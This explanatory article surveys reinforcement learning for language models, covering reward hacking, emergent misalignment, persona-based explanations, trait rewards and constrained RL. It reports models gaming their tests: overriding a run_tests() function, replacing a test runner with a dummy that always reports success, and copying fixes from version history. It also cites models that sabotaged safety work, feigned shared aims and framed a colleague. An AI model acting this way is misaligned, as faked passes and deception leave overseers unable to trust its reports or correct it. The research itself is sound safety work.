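# How training can steer what an AI system explores and learns, and whether the steering holds

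## What does a model explore in training, and why does it matter?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used RL for decades to build programs that play backgammon and Go and to control robots. Since 2022 it has also become a standard stage in building large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

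A system that learns this way learns from the range of behaviour it tries, which researchers call its exploration. Much of the older work on exploration is about efficiency, because a learner that only repeats what already works will miss better options, and one that experiments all the time gets little done. Safety researchers worry about unwanted behaviour, because a system will try some of it, and training makes it a habit if it scores well. Whoever decides what the system can try, what earns reward and how the adjustment works also decides, often without noticing, which abilities and habits the system ends up with.

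### How a language model gets its training

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the training program goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a treaty on plant breeding. Tülu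 3 405B, which had also gone through the later training stages, answered in two sentences and stopped.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect instructions paired with good responses, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in pretraining, but people have selected the text to show the model how an assistant should answer.

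In RL the model trains on responses it writes itself, which a grader scores. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a second network that predicts human preferences, or another language model acting as judge. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this fits older RL theory. The model is the policy, the rule that gives a probability to each possible action. Each action is the next token, which the policy chooses based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. Adding the chosen token to the text involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the policy's choices. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response.

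RL was at first a small part of total training compute. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that popularized RL with automatic checking, took 147,000 processor-hours of RL, compared with 2.8 million to pretrain its base model. RL's share has grown considerably since.

### One training step

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. Their set-up is typical enough to illustrate the procedure. Each training step used 16 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of 256 rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the current policy. Each run lasted 400 steps.

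For each problem in a training step, the policy writes 16 attempts, which differ because the sampler picks each token at random according to the policy's probabilities. The grader scores every attempt, and the program subtracts the average of the 16 scores from each score to get that attempt's advantage. The program then changes the weights slightly to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The next step starts from the changed policy.

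Shao and colleagues introduced this comparison within a group in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), under the name group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The method it displaced in many projects needed an extra network to estimate how well an average response would do. Taking the average from the group itself saves that expense. The version in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on reasoning about video, also divides by the spread of the scores:

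$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The change in the weights $\theta$ for a problem $x$ with $G$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ is then, in its simplest form,

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

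$\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to rollout $y_i$. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to move the weights to make that rollout more likely, and the advantage determines how far to move them and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. Practical versions also cap the size of each change and usually penalize the policy for drifting from the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of itself.

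The logarithm of a rollout's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the same advantage multiplies every token's term. If a program passes, the update makes both a clever line and the clumsy comment next to it more likely. Over many rollouts, the effects on accidental features like the comment tend to cancel out, but only if those features appear in failures as often as in successes.

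### What the policy never tries

The sum in the update runs over rollouts that the policy actually produced. A behaviour that never appears in a rollout has no term in the sum, and so training never reinforces it directly, however large a reward it would have earned. This is more than an accident of small samples. The quantity that RL tries to increase is the expected reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$, taken over all possible responses. Its exact gradient is

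$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

and each response enters with its own probability as a factor. A response that the policy almost never gives has almost no pull.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured the effect with a deliberately silly task. They gave models an all-or-nothing reward for producing a film quotation about a box of chocolates, and counted how often each model produced it in 10,000 samples before and after RL. Qwen3-8B started and finished at 0.00%. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 10%. Qwen2-7B started at 3.52%, plateaued for about 40 steps, and then climbed to 99.9%. One would expect this plateau from the formula, because each success makes the next a little more likely, so growth starts slowly and speeds up as successes become more common.

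A graded reward can get round the obstacle, because the policy then only needs to stumble on something slightly better than its usual output. When Clay and colleagues gave credit for closeness to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B rose to nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.9% correct to 10.2% with all-or-nothing reward, and to 92.2% when a second model gave partial credit for intermediate steps. They built that grader for a single problem whose solution they knew, an advantage few real training runs have. Even so, partial credit can lead a policy in small steps to behaviour it would never have reached in one jump, and this presumably applies to bad behaviour too.

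Reinforcing one response also indirectly changes others that the model never sampled, because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights. In some cases, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour of many kinds, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

How a language model explores depends on the sampler as well as the weights. Classical RL programs often explored by acting at random a small fraction of the time, which in a language model would mostly produce gibberish. Language models explore mainly by drawing tokens from their own probabilities, and trainers adjust how those tokens are drawn. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of 325 RL runs, used common settings that sharpen the probabilities towards the likeliest tokens and, at each position, discard the least likely tokens, which together hold roughly 5% of the probability. A behaviour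 that begins with a discarded token cannot start at that position, even if the model gave the token some probability.

### Reward hacking

A loophole is a flaw in a task or its scoring that lets a model earn a high reward without doing what the designers intended. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a loophole.

The programming problems that Wong and colleagues used contain a loophole. According to the prompt, a function named run_tests() will evaluate the solution, and the grader keeps its tests in a function of that name. If the model's answer defines another function with the same name, the new definition replaces the old one and the real tests never run. The model's version can return without testing anything, or print the results instead of checking them. A wrong program then receives the full 3.0 points for correctness plus 0.5 for compiling, the same as a correct one.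 In all ten runs without countermeasures, the model learned to cheat this way.

*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by the same three researchers, considered whether the model had misread the prompt as a request to write tests. Widespread misunderstanding seems unlikely, because the model cheated or tried to in only 0.09% of answers before training. The researchers also tried prompts that explained how the evaluation function worked, or that said defining it would override the evaluation, and the cheating still appeared within 200 steps. They ran each of these variants only once, so the result is only suggestive.

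A model can hack its reward while giving correct answers and without tampering. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training software agents, describes models that were asked to fix bugs in existing projects. The projects' version history still contained the official fixes, and the models found and copied them. In other tasks, they copied the missing code from leftover build files. The copied code worked, but the reward strengthened the models' ability to find existing answers. The developers responded by deleting the histories and the leftover copies of the code.

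A policy can learn a hack even when another strategy would earn more reward. Wong and colleagues also built a medical chat task in which agreeing with a physician's answer earned 1.0 and agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess earned 0.5. The policy still drifted towards agreeing with the patient, because that is easier to discover than a correct diagnosis and RL can only compare the attempts the policy makes.

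### Why rarity is weak protection

A cheat hardly ever seen before training may still matter, because a single success can get a large advantage. Suppose that 15 of the 16 rollouts in a group fail and one passes by cheating. If the pass scores 1 and the failures score 0, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The cheat's advantage is then (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about +3.87, and each failure's is about −0.26. Scoring the pass as 3 instead of 1 would not change these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

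The largest advantage a rollout in a group of 16 can have is +3.87, which it gets when it is the only success. If eight rollouts had passed, each would have received +1. If five had solved the problem honestly and one had cheated, all six would have received about +1.29, and most of the update would have reinforced honest solutions. When the policy cannot otherwise solve a problem, a single cheating rollout gets all the credit. If all 16 had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

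How often a run produces a cheat also depends on the number of attempts. A run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts per step has 102,400 rollouts. The table shows how often such a run should produce a cheat even if training never makes the cheat more likely, assuming the rollouts are independent.

| Chance of the cheat per rollout | Expected encounters in the run | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
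| 1 in 1,000 | 102 | practically certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

So a cheat with a 1 in 10,000 chance per sample should come up about ten times, and each time it may have the largest advantage in its group. Testing beforehand is a poor safeguard against a cheat this rare. A developer who drew 1,000 samples from the starting model would miss it about nine times in ten, and one who drew 10,000 would still miss it more than a third of the time.

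The runs in *Steering RL Training* support this. At a starting rate of 0.09%, a cheat or attempted cheat appears in a batch of 256 about once every four or five steps. The policy found the loophole within roughly 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, it cheated on about 79% of held-out problems, and on another 14% it gave a correct answer but replaced the tests anyway. Models trained the same way without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time.

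A model can find a cheat during training without coming to use it often. In the quotation experiment, Qwen2-1.5B started at a rate of 0.31%, more than three times the coding model's starting rate of cheating, but reached only 0.71%. One likely reason is that the coding cheat comes in many forms and earns reward on every problem, while the quotation had to be exact, but neither experiment tests that explanation. In a version of the same coding task, Deng and colleagues recorded the first step at which half of all rollouts were cheats, and found that a policy with a higher starting rate could take considerably longer to get there. Repeated runs of the same recipe also differed.

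They did find that drawing 32 or 64 rollouts per problem, instead of 16, can make the takeover happen earlier. This is partly because a rare cheat turns up in fewer steps when each step includes more attempts. With 16 problems a step, 64 rollouts each makes 1,024 attempts, four times the usual number. A larger group also increases the maximum advantage that a lone success can get, to about +7.9 with 64 rollouts.

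Their second loophole shows that a count of early misbehaviour can be badly misleading. In that task, a program only had to pass the worked examples printed in the question to earn full reward. At the start, most of the undeserved passes came from genuine attempts that were faulty. Programs that simply listed the expected outputs were much rarer, but they came to dominate.

### Two aims of safe exploration

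People use "safe exploration" for two goals. One is to avoid harm while the system is learning. A robot that learns to walk by falling over may break itself or injure a bystander, even if the finished robot walks perfectly. The other is to avoid ending up with a harmful system. A language model that replaces its tests inside a sealed practice environment injures nobody, but it keeps the habit after training. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions that developers who hand safety research to models that reward hack may get bad research.

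The goals can conflict. A barrier that stops a system from ever attempting something dangerous protects everyone during training, but it also keeps the dangerous act out of the rollouts, so training has no chance to make it less likely. If the barrier is removed at deployment, the policy may be as likely to attempt the act as it was at the start. A trainer who allows the act in a simulation and penalises it has a chance to make it less likely, but the system will have practised the act, and the trainer has to trust that the simulation is sealed.

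That trust matters more now that language models act through tools and networks. Wong and colleagues point to an incident in which agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in connection with a cybersecurity test. The agents were being evaluated, not trained. But RL on agent tasks gives a model similar tools over many thousands of rollouts, so harm during learning is now a concern for language models as well as robots.

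### Where a trainer can intervene

Clay and colleagues treat the base model, the prompts and the reward as the components that shape the outcome of RL. Counting limits on exploration, the wording of instructions and the update itself, a trainer has six places to act:

- The starting model determines which behaviours have a realistic chance of appearing in the early rollouts.
- The choice of tasks affects how often honest work succeeds and whether a loophole is within reach.
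- Limits on exploration rule out some actions, or make it costly for the policy to move far from the reference model.
- The reward decides which of the sampled behaviours grow, and a trainer can change it by repairing the scoring, penalising suspect rollouts or judging the method along with the result.
- The training prompt can forbid a behaviour or openly permit it, which may alter what the model learns from having done it.
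- The weight update can leave out chosen rollouts, or send their effects to a part of the network that developers can later remove.

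## How far does a narrow reward change behaviour elsewhere?

Each of these interventions targets a particular behaviour, but the model uses the same weights for other tasks, so its responses to questions that never came up in training can also change. Sometimes they change much more than the questions' similarity to the training tasks would suggest.

### Insecure code and bad advice

The best-known case came from supervised fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the rate of such answers at 20% on eight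 questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the model's general behaviour.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control that kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user wanted it for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The code was nearly identical in both runs, so learning to write it cannot explain why the first model praised dictators.

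Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 6,000 requests in each field. Fine-tuning on any of these sets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, more so than the insecure code did. A model trained only to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ten quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones. Mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the health answers were wrong, though for code the share of bad examples had to reach three quarters.

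The researchers then replaced the examples with a reward. o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, wrote its own responses on code, health, law and car maintenance, and a grader gave high scores to inaccurate ones. Misalignment appeared in many of these domains and increased as training went on. Versions of o3-mini without safety training showed substantially more of it. The reinforcement learning result matters because fine-tuning on another model's text could pass on traces of the prompt behind it. A reward is only one number per answer, which is too little information to describe a malicious character, so the broad misbehaviour presumably came from something already in the model.

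Narrow training can also make a grader favour harm in other domains. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model, a network that scores answers for use in RL, on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful answer counted as the better one. The model's preference for harm rose from 0% to between 86.0% and 97.3% in seven domains outside the training data. A policy trained against such a grader would earn reward for harm in all seven.

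### One character or many habits

The fullest statement of one explanation is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to continue text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, which requires it to represent what each of them would say next. Later training selects and refines one such character, or persona, called the Assistant. Each training example indicates what sort of character would give that answer, and training moves the Assistant towards characters of that sort.

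The simplest version treats training as updating on evidence. If $p(c)$ is the weight the model gives to character $c$, and $p(y \mid x, c)$ is the chance that this character would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then after training on the example the weight becomes

$$p(c \mid x, y) = \frac{p(c)\,p(y \mid x, c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,p(y \mid x, c')}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds start at 999 to 1 that the Assistant is careful rather than malicious. A careful programmer slips an unrequested security hole into code 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so half the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the chance of malice is about 5% after one example and about 71% after two. If the user had asked for insecure code for a course, both kinds of programmer would have supplied it, and the odds would hardly have moved. Inoculation prompting, in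 which trainers openly ask for an unwanted behaviour during training, relies on the same reasoning. Real training adjusts weights without calculating these odds, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this account is too strong for the evidence.

The rival account holds that the model learns separate habits, such as reading the test file and returning the expected output, each tied to the circumstances in which it was rewarded. These habits should carry over to tasks that resemble the training tasks and become less common as tasks become less similar. On this account, a model could learn to cheat persistently at programming without starting to praise dictators.

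The two accounts lead to different testable predictions. If training strengthens a character, the apparent intent behind an example should matter as much as its content, the effects should reach distant topics, and the representation of the character should exist before the narrow training starts. If training adds habits, the effects should be stronger on tasks more similar to the trained one, and framing should matter only where it changes when the habit applies. Nadaf also considers a third possibility, that some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to disturb unrelated behaviour.

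### Looking for the character inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the character inside GPT-4o by comparing the model's internal activity before and after training on bad answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. The feature also became more active when only 5% of a training set was bad, even though behavioural tests detected no misalignment at that level.

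Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to the features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which is roughly where a model would have learned about such characters if the persona account is right.

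Nadaf tried to isolate the structure before any bad training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, process the same response after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. The response was identical, so any difference in internal activity had to reflect the described speaker. The differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated domains, including code. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting those directions from its activity, and broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%. Deleting random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the same directions to the untouched model raised its misalignment step by step to 45.4%.

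These results strongly support the persona account, but two others from Nadaf's experiments fit it less well. First, the model with the deleted directions also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so the deletion may have blocked learning the advice itself and not just its spread to other behaviour. Second, the security-course control did not work as it had for Betley and colleagues. Models that Nadaf trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code presented as teaching material. The first weight update shifted the model slightly further towards misaligned answers in the insecure version, but that difference had disappeared from the model's answers by the end of training.

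A single evil character is too simple an explanation. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more inclined to talk about control and privacy violations, while models trained on bad advice were more inclined to harm the user with more bad advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately across eight models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways. If training does select a character, different data seem to select different characters, or different mixtures of them.

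### Does reward hacking spread?

Developers seldom set out to reward bad medical advice, but they do accidentally reward hacks, as the programming examples in the previous section showed. So it matters more whether a model that learns to cheat on tests gets worse in other ways.

The evidence is mixed. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on toy conversations, many unrelated to computers, in which the assistant exploits the way someone will grade its work. The hacking carried over to new tasks, including some that were more realistic and some that called for more blatant cheating. Some of the models, but not all, also became misaligned in ways unrelated to hacking. Jørgenvåg and colleagues went further in the title of a 2026 paper, *Reinforcement Learning Amplifies Emergent Misalignment from Harmless Rewards*. They claim that misalignment can spread even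 when the rewarded behaviour is harmless, and that RL makes the spread worse.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) told models about ways to hack Anthropic's own programming tasks, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to earlier training, and then trained them on those tasks with RL. The models that learned to hack also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety work and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

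Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, using four open models and programming tasks with three deliberate loopholes. The models learned to hack in most runs, but the wider misbehaviour appeared inconsistently. In one set of runs, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In the most misaligned of these runs, overall misalignment scores were 4.0% to 6.4%, and the models gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions only about 1% to 2% of the time. Much of the effect came from particular tests. In one, the model acts as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned about the hacks from documents did this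 in 65% of trials, but the rate was 39% in a second run of the same recipe. RL in general may also have caused some of the 7-billion-parameter model's misalignment, because the comparison model, which had no loopholes to exploit, also became slightly more misaligned.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. This comparison is good evidence that the hacking caused the rise, rather than the extra training alone.

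The clearest negative result is from Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of exploitable programming tasks without telling them that hacks existed. Both came to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before starting, and on some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on new tasks, including a chess test. But their behaviour barely changed on Betley and colleagues' questions or on six tests of sabotage, deception and similar conduct. They also missed easy exploits in unfamiliar settings, often because they gave up after trying one idea. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of hacking techniques and a mild inclination to use them, which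 is close to what the local-habits account predicts.

The reason this experiment came out so differently is unclear. Both models became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so they were not immune. Hints about the hacks may lead a model to treat hacking as a single trait with bad associations, whereas a model that finds dozens of tricks by chance may learn only the tricks. Training may also have been too weak. Wang and colleagues got an intermediate result when they trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Experiments that find no effect are also less likely to be published, so the published record may overstate how reliably learning to hack leads to other misbehaviour.

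Some effects of training stay local. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3, an open model, with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Its score on a school mathematics test fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction-following dropped by only two or three points. With 10,000 prompts of many kinds, random rewards severely lowered all three scores. Random rewards carry no information about the Assistant's character, which may be why the damage was mostly limited to tasks similar to the prompts the model trained on.

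### Rewarding good behaviour

If narrow training can change a model's character for the worse, it might also change it for the better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They had a language model write realistic conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation was designed to test one of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risk, and had its own criteria for a good response. One might invite the model being tested to overstate a medical claim, and another might involve a risky update to industrial equipment.

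They then ran RL on two copies of the same starting model, using the same amount of compute for each. One copy trained entirely on OpenAI's ordinary RL tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of those tasks with the trait conversations. On unseen conversations of the same type, the second model scored 0.607 and the first scored 0.406. The second model also did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, including tests of deception, reward hacking and health advice. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

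The training conversations covered twelve domains, so some of the improvement could have come from overlap with the tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two more models to check. For one, they limited the 5% to conversations about health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. On programming problems that no honest solution can pass, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400, though none of the health conversations concerned code. Its improvement on a general misalignment test, from 0.840 to 0.877, could easily have been chance. For the other model, they removed every health and science conversation from the trait data. It still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, some of which used criteria written by doctors.

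In a further run, a model trained on the same conversations but earned reward for being helpful and following instructions instead. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits produced significant improvements on seven of them. So reading about hard cases and practising answers to them was not enough to produce these improvements.

Some of the improvement came with more caution. The trait model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But among questions that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The model may also have become better at recognising tests, which is harder to rule out. It did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, but its average advantage was only 3.6 points.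 This suggests the effect is real but noticeably smaller in ordinary use than the headline figure.

Two other findings cast doubt on the idea that better character explains all of the results. The trait model improved by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and by 7.1 points on a software engineering benchmark. Honesty and caution might help with such work, but a model that was simply more careful or more capable would also do better on many alignment tests. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of only about 0.11. That is higher than chance would produce, but if a single underlying character governed all of these behaviours, the correlation should be much higher.

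### Prompts and training that push the other way

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the good behaviour. First they put instructions before the conversation telling the model to play a bad medical adviser. Averaged over five health and mental-health evaluations, the baseline model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. An instruction to give disallowed mental-health responses lowered the baseline's score to 0.184, but the trait model's only to about 0.423. The trait model still responded to instructions, since a prompt asking for careful medical advice improved both models by nearly the same amount. All of these tests concerned health, one of the domains in the trait data, so they provide little evidence about resistance to bad instructions in other domains, such as programming.

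For the second attempt they fine-tuned models on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall in the model with no RL | Fall in the trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

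Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the trait model. However, the comparison model in this test had been through no RL, whereas the baseline in the earlier tests had received ordinary RL with the same amount of compute. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the result therefore does not isolate the effect of the trait data, since a large amount of RL of any kind might have made the existing behaviour harder to change. Running the same fine-tuning on the ordinary RL baseline would help to distinguish the two explanations.

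### Are the good and bad results symmetrical?

In both experiments, training in one field changed behaviour in others, and the effect depended on more than the subject matter. For Betley and colleagues it depended on the apparent purpose of the code, and for Jagadeesh and colleagues on what the grader rewarded. However, the insecure-code training was narrower because it taught one specific fault. The health-only run covered one subject, but its grader rewarded beneficial behaviour in general, which is much closer to the qualities that the evaluations measured. To mirror the insecure-code experiment, a study would have to reward something as specific as secure code, then test whether honesty improved in medical conversations.

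OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that became less active in misaligned models. Restoring them moved the models back towards good behaviour, but suppressing them in the original model often did little to make it misbehave. In contrast, activating the toxic persona feature and related features made the original model misbehave, and suppressing them in misaligned models improved behaviour. Good behaviour may therefore depend partly on features that suppress bad characters, and not only on the absence of those characters.

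Fine-tuning on good examples seemed to repair the damage quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, which left 0.1% misalignment. A similar amount of correct health advice left 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with results like this. In its experiments, a few good examples also appeared to erase misalignment almost at once, but most of the speed came from a difference in response length between the two datasets. When the lengths were matched, repeated rounds of training could move the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

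There is also much less evidence for broad improvement than for emergent misalignment. Several groups have produced emergent misalignment in many models, including small open ones that anyone can retrain. The evidence that trait rewards improve behaviour broadly comes mainly from one company's experiments on its own models, scored partly with its own tests. The closest to a matched comparison is the o3-mini experiment, in which Wang and colleagues ran RL on the same subjects with one grader that rewarded wrong answers and another that rewarded right ones. But their test counted only malicious or illegal answers, so a model that gave almost none before training had almost no room to improve.

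## Can exploration be kept inside fixed limits?

If training on one bad behaviour can encourage others, an obvious precaution is to keep the policy from trying it. Robotics researchers have long worked on this, because a robot can hurt someone on its first attempt. Some limit how much harm the learner may cause, and others block dangerous actions or have the learner ask a person for help. People who train language models more often use a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model.

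### A budget for harm

The usual way to write down a safety limit is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward. A CMDP adds a cost for each action and a limit on the total. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe RL methods, use this form:

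$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $d$ is the limit, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. For a delivery robot, the reward might be the number of parcels delivered and the cost the number of collisions.

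A designer could simply subtract collisions from the reward, but would then have to guess how many parcels a collision is worth. A Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$, lets the training program find that price. Writing $J_r$ for expected total reward and $J_c$ for expected total cost, the program trains the policy to increase

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

and after each round it adjusts the price according to the measured cost $\hat J_c$, with a step size $\eta$:

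$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$$

Suppose a shortcut through a hazard earns 3 extra points of reward and adds 5 units of cost. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the shortcut still gains 2 points after the penalty, so the policy learns to take it. $\lambda$ keeps rising while total cost is over the limit, and once $\lambda$ passes 0.6, the penalty exceeds the extra reward. If the policy then becomes more cautious than the limit requires, $\lambda$ falls again.

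The same formula can apply to text. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) attach costs to things like toxicity or revealing private data. Since nobody can list every toxic sentence, they propose learning the cost functions from examples of good and bad behaviour, and they tried this in a small text-based navigation task. A learned cost function can have flaws, just as a learned reward can, and the limit doesn't prevent harm that the cost function misses.

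### Violations on the way to a safe policy

A CMDP limits average cost. With a limit of 25 per episode, a policy could have a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 2,500 in the hundredth and still satisfy the limit. The multiplier also rises only after the measured cost has gone over the limit, so violations have to occur before the method can learn a multiplier high enough to prevent them.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep the policy close to the limit throughout training. Their method (CPO) looks for the update that most increases estimated reward under two conditions. The estimated cost must stay below the limit, and the new policy must stay close to the previous one. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which grows as the two policies' action probabilities move apart, and they cap it at a small number $\delta$. They proved that the next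 policy's cost then satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average change in expected cost, over all states, from taking the new policy's action instead of the old one's. The guarantee is weaker than it looks. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$, so even an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 allows a cost 140 above the limit. Real overshoots may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't promise that. The version that runs on a computer also only approximates the update in the proof.

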